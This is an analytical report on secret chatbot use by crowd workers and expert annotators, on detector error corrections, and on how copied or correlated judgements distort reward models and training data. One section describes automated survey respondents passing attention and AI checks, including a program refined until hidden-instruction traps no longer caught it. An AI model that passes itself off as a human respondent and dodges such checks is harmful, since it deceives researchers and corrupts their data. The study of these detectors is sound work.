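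Workers used ChatGPT for 7,100 submissions, or 1% of the total, and the rate did not rise over more than three years. But 68% of the workers had used it at least once, so the survey, in which 11% admitted this, probably undercounted them, even though not everyone surveyed used ChatGPT regularly. Twenty-one workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions.

The 1% is consistent with the earlier estimates of about a third, because most Prolific tasks are nothing like summarising a medical abstract. If one task in fifty were as tempting to hand to a model, and workers used one on a third of those tasks, that alone would account for 0.7% of all submissions.

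Over half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and over half involved a subjective judgment, such as a preference or evaluation. Workers were more likely to get help on longer and better-paid tasks. Sehgal and colleagues excluded tasks longer than two hours, but rubric projects can take several hours per task, so the rate in annotation could well be higher than 1%.

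The method could miss some language model use, because the researchers saw only ChatGPT histories and three quarters of the donors used another AI service more than once a month. The researchers also had to rely on people willing to share their histories. But they studied only regular ChatGPT users and counted help that a study may have allowed, both of which would push the estimate up.

### Automated respondents

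A person who consults a chatbot still reads at least some of the questions, but completing a survey may no longer require a person to read any. In 2025, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed that a program he built could complete surveys by itself, give coherent answers and pass his checks for attention and for AI. In an abstract reprinted in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), he concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response comes from a human.

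Critics accused Westwood of treating that demonstration of what is possible as evidence of what is happening. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish a person who gets help from a model, a program that completes a survey when someone gives it the link, and a program that maintains a platform account without human involvement. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second. Platforms such as Prolific verify identities and track behaviour over time, which makes the third much harder. One of the critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

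Two audits from 2026 suggest that automated respondents are rare on the better platforms. In a study that Prolific funded, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a person probably had not written, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* On Mechanical Turk the share was about 16%. The flagged answers were poor, whereas chatbots outperformed people on the same survey, so the flagged answers probably came from older kinds of scripts. Westwood objected that outsiders could not check the result because Prolific had not released its detector.

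In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) set traps such as invisible instructions that only a program would read. They first tested the traps on 211 people in person, and 2.4% failed. On seven platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers in July 2026. The researchers published their materials.

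One program did pass every detection test it was given. Its designer knew the tests in advance and refined it until the researchers could no longer detect it. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. Using it on low-paid surveys would therefore lose money, but expert annotation pays more. At $50 an hour, 22.5 minutes of work earns almost $19, so a similar program would make a profit if it could do the work well enough to pass review.

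### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

A detector's raw count mixes machine-written answers that it caught with human answers that it wrongly flagged. The true positive rate is the share of machine-written answers it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of human answers it flags by mistake. If both are known, the true share follows:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

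Suppose a detector flags 35% of a batch of answers, catches 90% of machine-written answers and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. The true share of machine-written answers is then (0.35 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 35%. The correction changes almost nothing in this example because the detector misses about 35 machine-written answers in every 1,000 and wrongly flags about 32 human ones, so the errors nearly cancel.

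The errors matter much more when few people cheat. If 50 annotators in 1,000 use a model, the same detector catches 45 of them. It also flags 5% of the 950 honest annotators, or 47 to 48 people, so about half of those it flags are innocent. At the 1% rate on Prolific, the innocent share would be about 85%. A detector can therefore be good enough to estimate how common cheating is and still be a bad basis for dismissing anyone.

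Repeated checks help. If a vendor acts only when two separate tasks by the same person are flagged, it catches about 40 of the 50 cheats and accuses only two or three honest people. But this assumes that mistakes on the two tasks are independent. A person who naturally writes in a smooth, formulaic style could be flagged every time, and professional copywriters may be especially at risk.

In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) asked language models to judge whether answers to seven surveys were machine-written. Four of the surveys dated from 2021, before ChatGPT, so any flags there were presumably mistakes. GPT-3.5 flagged 6% of those answers on average, and GPT-4 flagged 42%. In the three later surveys, they flagged 31% and 54%.

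If both models detect 90% of machine-written answers, the formula lowers their very different raw results to 29% and 24%. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the agreement may be partly coincidence.

The formula can also fail. In one 2023 survey, GPT-4 flagged 32% of the answers, less than its average false positive rate, so the formula gives a true share of −21%. Answers in that survey averaged 14 words, about half the length of those in the 2021 surveys, so the old error rate probably did not apply. A vendor therefore needs to test its detector on human text of the same kind as the text it wants to check, written either before ChatGPT or under supervision.

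The same correction lowers the Prolific result of Zhang, Walatka and colleagues from 6% to just under 4%, if their traps catch every automated respondent. It barely changes the Mechanical Turk figure.

### Inside the data vendors

There is much less evidence from companies that produce training data. The best-known case comes from internal Scale AI records, covering March 2023 to April 2024, that were leaked to Inc. magazine. The records concern Bulba Experts, a programme that supplied training data for Google's AI. The programme was meant to use experts, but contributors submitted worthless text and answers generated with ChatGPT. Scale replied that it had safeguards to find and remove spam before delivery.

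Both accounts can be true, because the records cover what annotators submitted and Scale's reply concerns the data it delivered. But filtering works best on gibberish. If a quarter of submissions were machine-written and the filter caught 90% of them while rejecting 5% of the human ones, about 3% of the delivered data would still be machine-written. If the machine-written submissions were competent chatbot answers and the filter caught only half of them, the share would be about 15%. The records don't include a rate that would show which estimate is closer.

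An annotator in Dzieza's feature for The Verge turned to chatbots after her time limit was cut. One case can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that a vendor that shortens time limits can cause the chatbot use it then pays for software to detect.

### When the answer is a click

Language model use is harder to detect in preference comparisons than in writing. An annotator who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and clicks on its choice leaves the same record as one who read both carefully, with no text for a classifier to examine. Prolific's detector covers only open-ended questions.

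Vendors often mix in questions with known answers to catch careless work. These questions can test facts but not taste, and a chatbot would probably answer the factual ones correctly anyway. Checking whether annotators agree with each other does not help either, because annotators who copy from the same model agree more often.

Peer prediction is a way to score annotators without knowing the right answers. It relies on agreement between careful readers, who tend to notice the same thing when one answer really is better. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to annotators who may be copying a model.

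The buyer asks a language model to judge the same comparisons, then groups them by the model's choice. Among those where the model chose answer A, the method measures how often each annotator agrees with a colleague on the same comparison. It then subtracts how often the annotator's choice on one comparison matches the colleague's choice on a different one, which is how often they would agree simply because both usually choose A.

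Suppose that careful annotators choose A in 70% of these comparisons.

| Pair of annotators | Agree on the same comparison | Match on different comparisons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful readers | 72% | 58% | 14 |
| A careful reader and someone copying the model | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Two people copying the model | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The 58% is the agreement expected by chance when both people choose A 70% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A simple agreement check would rank the two copiers first and barely distinguish the other two pairs. The score counts only what people noticed beyond the model's answer.

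The method needs at least two people to judge each comparison. It also requires that, after accounting for the model's answer, careful annotators agree with each other more than copiers agree with them or with one another. In tests on real data, this condition held when the buyer and the copiers used the same model, but it could fail when they used different models.

One of the datasets contained 10,461 preference comparisons, each judged by two ordinary annotators and two experts. The researchers replaced some of the annotators with simulated cheats, including some who copied GPT-4. They then measured how often a randomly chosen honest annotator scored above a randomly chosen cheat. Guessing would give 50%. The new method averaged 85%, compared with 70% for the best alternatives.

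That is useful for judging a whole dataset or deciding whose work to review, but too low to justify dismissing annotators automatically. Some real annotators scored below the average simulated cheat, perhaps because they had difficult comparisons or had themselves been cheating. The simulated cheats were also simple. An annotator who forms an opinion and then lets a chatbot change it when the choice is close is much harder to catch.

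Better models could also weaken the method. Before the correction, GPT-4's choices already agreed more closely with humans' than two experts' choices did with each other. If newer models predict careful judgements even better, less of the agreement between humans will be left for the method to reward.

### Requests, monitoring, identity checks and pay

The Prolific experiment with 720 workers is the best test of simple measures. It combined three kinds of instruction with three levels of difficulty, and the preprint gives the estimated rate of model use for each combination:

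| Instruction | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about AI | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Use your own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Directly asking workers not to use language models, and also making the models harder to use, cut use by nearly half. Each group had only about 80 people, so small differences between groups mean little. The request also warned workers that the researchers would monitor them, so part of its effect may have come from fear of being caught.

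Such measures can also make the work worse. Workers who had been told not to use AI kept fewer of the abstract's key terms. Xu and Malkin disabled copy and paste for a separate group of 51 people on Mechanical Turk. At least 27.5% may still have used a model, far below the 84% seen without the block, but 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

Monitoring software records keystrokes, time or the screen. It can catch someone who pastes a finished answer, but it will usually miss someone using a chatbot on a phone, especially if the task only requires clicking. Pasting also doesn't prove that someone used a model. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) report in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific tried to copy or paste something. Some were plainly using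 a model, including one whose answer contained the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do", but others may have had innocent reasons.

Speed is an even weaker signal, but in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed model use relied on speed to detect it. Workers who admitted using a model to summarise abstracts took 22% less time than the rest. In the drone survey, suspected users typically took about four minutes longer, although that difference could be due to chance.

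Identity checks make it harder to run many accounts, buy someone else's or leave a program to do the work, which probably helps explain why Prolific does so much better than Mechanical Turk. But they do not stop a verified editor from opening a chatbot. Live video sessions or spoken answers would make that harder, and one researcher told Stanford's business school that some survey software already accepts voice recordings in place of text. Because of cost and privacy, supervision is more realistic for a small sample than for a whole project.

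Rules against AI use also need enforcement. Sehgal and colleagues found that Prolific workers were paid for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions that had received a decision, almost the same share as for unassisted ones. In 60 of the assisted cases they identified, the instructions explicitly banned AI, and the researchers who ran those studies paid for every one. Most buyers probably never noticed the AI use. Even among the 44 who had, 30% took no action against the workers, and 14% kept the suspect answers and treated them like any others. Some of that restraint is sensible, because detectors often flag honest work.

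The heaviest users are a better target because they account for much of the cheating. Without the top 21, the rate among the Prolific workers would have fallen from 1% to 0.4%. A vendor that reviews patterns across each person's whole record could stop much of the cheating while leaving most people alone, and would have far more evidence against anyone it dismissed.

Higher pay might reduce model use, but none of these studies tested it. On Prolific, better-paid tasks had more model use, perhaps because they were harder. The form of payment probably matters more than the amount. Someone paid per task earns more by finishing quickly, so a higher fee also increases the reward for using a chatbot. Hourly pay with a realistic time limit removes most of that incentive. Secure work should also help, since a person who expects months of income has more to lose than one whose project may end within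 days.

A vendor could also permit model use openly, as Skywork did, but the buyer would then no longer get an independent human judgement.

### From crowd workers to expert annotators

Most of this evidence concerns crowd workers who summarised texts or answered surveys for a few dollars at most, so neither the 1% nor the 33% figure should be applied to vetted experts doing preference work. Experts may be less likely to use a model secretly, because they have more to lose and many are monitored. Some projects also accept only requests that a model fails, so copying that model's answer would defeat the purpose, although a chatbot could still draft the rubric. But experts' tasks are longer and more tiring, their time limits have been shrinking, and a click doesn't show whether a model made the choice, all of which could make secret use more likely.

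A vendor could measure the rate without accusing anyone. It would have a random sample of its experts make comparisons in a supervised video session and check how often they chose the same answer as a popular chatbot, then do the same for similar comparisons made without supervision. Suppose the experts match the chatbot 65% of the time under supervision and 70% without it. Someone who copies the chatbot would match it every time, so the formula for detector errors applies, with a false positive rate of 65% and a true positive rate of 100%. The estimated share of copied judgements is (0.70 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 14%.

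The estimate would be rough, since supervision may make people more careful and the experts may use a different chatbot. But it would replace guesses based on $1 summaries, and it would cost little compared with the millions of dollars a day that the largest vendors pay annotators.

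## Controlled comparisons of expert, lay and model judgements of writing

Trained writers notice faults in machine-written prose that general readers tolerate and that many models miss. Experiments since 2024 also suggest that a developer can capture part of this skill with about a thousand edited paragraphs. But experts often disagree with one another, and general readers do not always share their taste.

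### Writers' edits as a training signal

Preference comparisons work badly when both answers are poor. The annotator has to pick one, and the choice does not record what was wrong with either. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, asked writers to repair the text instead. Each repaired paragraph forms a preference pair with the original, and the two differ only where the writer saw a problem.

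The 18 writers had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual US qualification in creative writing. They made 8,035 changes to 1,057 paragraphs, mostly literary fiction, generated by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the changes, poor sentence structure for 20%, needless explanation for 18% and clichés for 17%. The paragraphs from all three models had much the same faults.

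Some edits required the writer to invent details as well as cut. In one paragraph, the writer replaced "the unsaid words that floated between them" with the fact the character had kept back, that her boyfriend was black.

Twelve of the writers then ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs: the original, a writer's edit and a model's edit. Three people ranked each set, and nobody judged a paragraph they had worked on. The writer's edit came first in 65% of the 600 rankings, the original came last in 60%, and the model's edits fell in between. The model's edits did equally well whether the model found the faults itself or a writer had marked them, so the writers' remaining advantage probably came from how they rewrote the faults. However, the judges had the same kind of training as the editors and may have favoured edits that matched their own taste.

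Seven months later, in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,000 of these edited pairs to train a reward model. Each pair provided two training tasks. One was to identify the edited version when given both paragraphs, and the other was to predict the quality score, from 1 to 10, that the writer had given a single paragraph. At the writers' rate of $100 for every 25 paragraphs, 1,000 pairs would cost about $4,000.

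The researchers tested the reward model on 4,729 comparisons from five datasets. The table gives the percentage that the reward model and two OpenAI models judged correctly. One of the OpenAI models, o3, reasons at length before answering. Guessing would score 50% on average.

| Texts compared | Reward model trained on edits | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short human and machine texts | 99.8 | 67.7 | 7.5 |
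| Long pieces by people and models | 80.6 | 85.4 | 56.2 |
| Machine drafts and edited versions | 72.6 | 41.4 | 37.8 |
| Award-winning authors and MFA students imitating them | 67.3 | 67.5 | 47.7 |
| Chatbot answers judged by the public | 51.0 | 59.6 | 55.4 |
| Average | 74.3 | 64.3 | 40.9 |

The average exaggerates the reward model's advantage. A commercial AI detector scored 100% on the first dataset, so the human text was always the right answer there. A judge needed only to recognise machine writing. Without that dataset, the reward model averages 67.9% and o3 63.5%.

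The reward model's clearest advantage was on edited drafts, the kind of material it was trained on. It did no better than o3 when people had written both texts, and its accuracy in predicting the public's choices was close to chance. It seems to have learned from the edits to recognise faults typical of machine writing, which is a narrower skill than judging writing in general.

That narrower skill is still useful for training. In a final test, the reward model chose the best of 20 edited versions of a machine-written draft. Nine professional writers ranked its choice against a random edit and the original draft, for 100 drafts in fiction, non-fiction and marketing. The reward model's choice had an average rank of 1.58, ahead of the random edit at 2.09 and the draft at 2.26. When its scores for two versions differed by half a point or less, an individual writer agreed with it only 55% of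 the time. When they differed by more than three points, agreement rose to 80%. It could therefore help train a model to avoid clearly bad prose, but was little help in choosing between two good versions.

### Trained writers and general readers

The best comparison of expert and lay taste is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The researchers asked 28 writers from leading US MFA programmes to write passages of up to 450 words imitating 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style. The writers and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific then compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work.

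In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors by training it further on that author's complete works, except for the original passage that the writers and models had to imitate.

The published effect sizes are odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. Each ratio divides the odds that readers chose the machine's passage by the odds that they chose the human's. Because readers had only two options, the result is the square of the ordinary odds. If readers choose the machine's passage 74% of the time, the ordinary odds are 0.74 / 0.26, or about 2.8, and the published ratio is about 8. The table converts the ratios back into percentages.

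| Readers and question | Machine chosen, instructions only | Machine chosen, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% (odds ratio 0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| Trained writers: better written | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |
| General readers: better written | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |

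Before fine-tuning, trained writers judged the human passage to be of higher quality almost three times out of four, while general readers tended to prefer the machine's. A reward model trained on the general readers' choices would have pushed a model towards prose that the trained writers disliked.

Secret chatbot use is unlikely to explain the general readers' preference. If they had been evenly divided, about 14% of them would have had to copy their answers from a chatbot that always chose the machine's passage for the share choosing it to reach 57%. Among regular ChatGPT users on Prolific, about 1% of submissions were AI-assisted.

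After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the machine's passages, the trained writers by a smaller margin. An AI detector flagged 97% of the passages written from instructions alone but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, the trained writers had marked down passages that sounded like a machine, but general readers had not. Clichés accounted for about a sixth of the earlier link between a passage being detectable as AI and losing the comparison.

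The improvement came from finished books, which developers may have to license, and required no new judgements. This weakens the argument that developers need a steady supply of writers as annotators. Training the model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author. The MFA writers would have charged $25,000 for that many words, though the model's output would still have needed editing to become a book.

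The experiment is limited because each fine-tuned model wrote only one passage, so the second round rests on 30 machine passages, each compared with three human ones. The human writers were also imitating someone else, which most of them don't do for a living. A model could learn to reproduce a known author's voice from books without learning to judge an unfamiliar one.

### Reward models tested on taste

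Developers could also try to learn taste from the public. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used votes from a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to the same prompt. It paired two stories only if the one posted later had clearly more votes, and it corrected for readers' tendency to favour longer stories. Reward models trained on 43,827 pairs predicted readers' favourites in 78% of 2,480 new pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model tested as a judge, was right on 73%.

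Careful selection of pairs mattered more than their number. Reward models trained on much larger but less carefully filtered sets levelled off at 65% or 70%.

The trained reward model did much worse on machine-written stories. Fein and colleagues had OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst story for each prompt. Forty-six crowd workers compared these pairs and chose the reward model's best story 57% of the time and its worst 41%. If the reward model had learned what these readers liked, its best and worst of 64 stories should have been fairly easy to tell apart. This is a concern for RLHF, where the reward model scores only machine-written answers.

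*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test, comparing only pieces without obvious errors or large differences in length. Eleven trained annotators scored machine-written pieces from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional effect. The study kept 1,800 pairs, a third of them in Chinese, in which at least two of three annotators agreed on the better piece.

Four conventional reward models chose correctly 52.7% of the time on average, and 14 language models used as judges averaged 53.9%. Reward models score around 95% on a standard test of spotting errors and unsafe answers. The 52.7% figure may be unreliable because two of the eight results behind it are almost identical, which looks like a copying mistake. Without those two, the average is about 55%, which is still poor.

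The 81.8% accuracy that Ying and colleagues report for reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing is one model's score in English. That model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two models of this type scored between 50% and 63%. Fein and colleagues found that written reasoning reduced accuracy from 78% to 72%. Reasoning alone is therefore not a reliable way to make a model judge writing well.

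There is less evidence about newer models. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tests model judges on creative writing with 263 of the same pairs, so its results still depend on the taste of the same 11 annotators. The problem persists in models newer than those of 2025, at least for academic prose. In Meta's 2026 study of academic papers, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 preferred machine-written sections to published ones until the researchers gave them better rubrics.

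### Models as annotators of other material

Models do better as annotators when the questions have clearer answers. *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with crowd workers on 6,183 tweets and news articles. The tasks included identifying a text's topic and the writer's position on an issue. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average and cost less than a third of a cent per label, about a thirtieth of the price on Mechanical Turk.

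*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on AI feedback performed about as well as models trained on human feedback at summarising and at helpful and harmless conversation. These early results made it reasonable to replace people in routine annotation, but neither study tested literary judgement.

Professional material is harder for models to label. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, gave models 1,000 items that experts had labelled in finance, law and biomedicine, along with the written guidelines those experts had followed. Four standard models matched the experts on 64% to 69% of items. Within law alone, agreement ranged from about 85% on one task to about 45% on another. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly lowered all four averages. The study had no lay annotators, so it does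 not show whether lay people would have done better.

Even fairly accurate labels can lead to wrong conclusions if the errors are consistent. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 models repeat 37 annotation tasks from social science and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Labels from the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and those from small models about half the time. Agreement among human annotators on a task did not predict the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion with a model's labels.

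Even small sets of human labels were valuable. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, researchers reported a nonexistent effect about 10% of the time. The rate was 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without correcting for the models' errors. Consistent errors can also distort the training of a reward model, although this differs from testing a hypothesis. A developer that relies mainly on AI feedback therefore has good reason to keep a small human sample as a check.

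### When models agree with one another

Models often agree with one another more than people do, which may mean that they are more reliable or that they share a bias. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked three PhD students and six models to choose the better of two answers to 300 Chinese-language prompts on university subjects. Any two students agreed on 77% to 80% of the pairs, while any two models agreed on about 90% to 96%. Jin and colleagues treat the models' agreement as a sign of reliability.

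The agreement between students and models helps to separate the two explanations. If each judge has a fixed chance of finding the better answer and their mistakes are independent, the students' average agreement of 78% implies that each student was right about 88% of the time, and the models' average of 93% implies that each model was right about 96% of the time. A student and a model should then agree on about 85% of the pairs (0.88 × 0.96 + 0.12 × 0.04), and they actually agreed on 83%.

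Reliability can therefore explain most of the models' agreement on these prompts. The small remainder may come from a modest shared bias, or from people and models finding different questions hard. The calculation would miss any bias the students and models shared, such as a preference for longer answers.

Models share a much larger bias when they compare human and machine prose. In the first dataset of *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, GPT-4o chose the machine's text in 92.5% of comparisons and o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, chose it in 74.2%. Both models must therefore have made the same mistake in at least 66.7% of comparisons (92.5 + 74.2 − 100). In those cases, a developer who treated their agreement as confirmation would have become more confident in a wrong answer.

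Letting models discuss their answers only partly solves this problem. When Tseng and colleagues had groups of three models compare their reasoning over two rounds, agreement became almost perfect and accuracy improved. But the groups sometimes settled on a wrong label even when one model had started with the right one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, whether it was right or wrong.

### The case against relying on experts

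Experts disagree a good deal about prose. The rankings in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* scored 0.505 on a scale of agreement from 0 to 1, where three people ranking at random would average 0.33. When three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made about nine changes per paragraph and the others about six. The passages they marked overlapped by 57%, or 23% if a match also required naming the same fault. The best models reached 21% on the stricter measure. Writers also used the quality scale differently, with one giving the machine drafts a median of 7 out of 10 and another a median of 2.

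A developer that hires a single editor may teach its model that editor's habits. Hiring several editors reduces the problem, but the writers in all three Chakrabarty studies came from US MFA programmes. Their agreement could partly reflect what those programmes teach, and a thriller writer or an advertising copywriter might have made different choices.

General readers disagree even more than trained writers. In the imitation experiment, agreement about quality was 0.41 among trained writers and 0.08 among general readers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two trained writers would choose the same passage about 77% of the time, and two general readers about 55%. The general readers may have had more varied tastes or may have read less carefully; the figures don't show which. Either way, a developer would need many more general readers than trained writers to measure an average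 preference precisely.

A more serious objection is that most of a chatbot's customers are general readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI-written passages. The reward model trained on writers' edits predicted the public's choices with 51% accuracy, so paying for expert judgements can produce a model that is worse at predicting what the public prefers.

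A preference in a short comparison may not last. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the machine-written paragraphs that the MFA writers edited, and all three models repeated phrases such as "hung in the air". A reader can't see this repetition in a single paragraph, but an editor who has worked through a hundred has reason to object to it, and a customer who uses the same chatbot every day might too. General readers may also prefer prose because it sounds smooth or confident, though Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test why they chose as they did. Anthropic's early annotators made a similar mistake when they preferred replies with web links that did not work.

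Expertise probably matters most when a text implies a quality without stating it. *Measuring complex constructs in large-scale text with computational social mixed methods*, a guide for researchers, makes this point about annotation in general. Crowd workers can match experts when plain wording gives the answer, as when a medical note uses "because of" to name a cause. In prose, most people can spot a repeated word, but it takes more skill to see that a scene explains what the reader has already understood.

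A longer experiment could test whether experts anticipate what the public comes to dislike. General readers would each use a chatbot trained on either experts' choices or the public's, and rate its prose at the start and again after several weeks. If ratings fell faster for the version trained on the public's choices, developers would have a commercial reason to pay for expert judgement.

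## What training experiments show when human data is partly machine-made

When a developer pays for an editor's judgement but gets a chatbot's, the harm depends on how often the two disagree. Experiments suggest that reward models tolerate a lot of random error, and that models can learn from large amounts of machine-made text if some human data remains. Neither result shows what happens when experts secretly copy a chatbot, because copied mistakes are not random and the developer cannot tell which data is human.

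### Copied judgements and careless ones

Suppose that people prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, but a popular chatbot picks A only 40% of the time. If annotators copy the chatbot for a share q of their judgements, the recorded preference for A is:

recorded share = (1 − q) × 0.70 + q × 0.40

When q is 0.4, this gives 0.42 + 0.16, or 58%. A is still preferred more often, but the reward gap implied by the Bradley-Terry formula falls from 0.85 to 0.32, so training pushes the model towards A much more weakly. Once q passes two thirds, the recorded share drops below 50% and the reward model learns to score B higher.

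Annotators who click at random, by contrast, pull the recorded share towards 50% but never past it. To reverse the order, random errors would have to flip more than half of all labels, and guessing flips only about half. The table shows the recorded share for A when annotators click at random or copy one of two chatbots.

| Share of judgements clicked at random or copied | Random clicks | Chatbot that picks A 40% of the time | Chatbot that picks A 10% of the time |
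|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 67% | 64% |
| 40% | 62% | 58% | 46% |
| 70% | 56% | 49% | 28% |

At 10% the columns differ little, and at 1%, the rate of AI use among ChatGPT users on Prolific, the differences would be negligible. By 40%, the more biased chatbot has reversed the preference.

Copying a chatbot's answers does little harm where the chatbot and people agree. Liu and colleagues found that language models labelled mathematics and code more reliably than people did, so secret copying might improve that data. They also found strong biases in the models' early annotations, and these biases differed between models. Copying is more likely to do damage in prose, since trained writers preferred human passages that many model judges marked down. A reward model trained on copied labels could therefore score well on a general test but rank worse essays above better ones.

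### Experiments with wrong labels

Reward models tolerate random labeling errors well. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that their accuracy barely changed until 30% to 40% of labels had been flipped, although their confidence fell earlier. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones. With a quarter of the labels random, the reward model scored 80.4% on RewardBench, a standard test, close to its score with clean data. With half random it scored 75.7%, and with all random 53.2%, close to chance. A random label is right half the time, so replacing half the labels flips only about a quarter of them. The second study therefore found some loss of accuracy at a lower error rate than the first.

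The final model may degrade more than these scores suggest. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) tested summaries and dialogue and found that performance could be highly sensitive to the error rate. This may be because an accuracy test checks only which answer gets the higher reward, while reinforcement learning also depends on how much higher it is.

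Human data also contains many errors when no chatbot is involved. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset are noisy. Anthropic's researchers had disagreed with the workers about as often, though some of that was presumably difference of opinion. Disagreement is more common on complex or ambiguous prompts, according to the 2026 paper, so even ordinary human error is not spread at random.

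A model can sometimes correct such data. *RLTHF* (2025) describes an experiment that reversed the labels a model disputed, which were 25% of those in the Anthropic dataset and 20% of those in a dataset of summaries. Models trained on the altered labels improved more than models trained on the originals. The effect of copying a model's judgement therefore depends on the judgement the annotator would otherwise have given. Copying may do no harm when it replaces a hurried crowd worker's click, but considerable harm when it replaces an editor's careful reading.

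### Why more annotators may not help

Averaging many judgements cancels mistakes only if people make them independently. If the mistakes of any two annotators have a correlation of r, the average of n judgements is about as reliable as this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 100 annotators and a correlation of 0.1, the result is 100 / 10.9, or about 9. With 1,000 annotators it is 9.9, and adding more can't raise it above 10.

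Secret copying can easily produce a correlation of that size. Suppose that 32 of 100 annotators copy the same chatbot, and that the chatbot is wrong as often as the other 68, who work independently. The 32 are in effect one opinion counted 32 times, so the effective number of independent judgements is 100² / (32² + 68), or again about 9. Developers rarely buy 100 judgements of one comparison, but a reward model in effect averages over many similar comparisons, and that averaging doesn't remove a shared bias either.

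Using several different chatbots would help less than it seems, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models' mistakes had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they differed from the human majority 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together.

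Better models can still make many of the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared models' choices between two answers with trusted labels. Five smaller open models, each prompted in two different ways to make ten judges, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their mistakes had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. A majority vote of the three was still right more often than a vote of 11 more varied models, 93.3% compared with 91.5%. But annotators who each consulted a different leading chatbot would add little to one another's judgements.

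### Training on a model's own text

Research on model collapse examines what happens when one model's output is used to train the next. It concerns demonstrations and other training text more than preference labels. Researchers disagree about what counts as collapse. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) identifies at least eight definitions, so two papers that use different definitions can reach opposite conclusions without contradicting each other.

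The basic mechanism is that rare things get lost. If a phrase appears in one text in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on a sample that misses the phrase is unlikely to learn it, and later models trained on that model's output are unlikely to recover it.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed that a language model of 125 million parameters predicts real text less well when it is trained on the output of earlier versions. They trained the model on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations, trained the next version on those, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Training on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34. Versions trained only on generated text scored 20 to 28 points above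 34, which was still better than the model's score before this training. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original articles at each step, the loss was minor.

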